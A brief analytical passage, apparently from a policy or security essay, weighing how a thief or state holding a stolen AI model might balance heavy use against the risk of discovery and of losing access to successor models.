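A thief has reason to use a stolen model heavily before newer ones overtake it, but heavy use makes discovery more likely and could leave the thief without access to the model's successors. A state might therefore use the model intensively for research on its own machines, where outsiders see little of it, and in only a few operations abroad.
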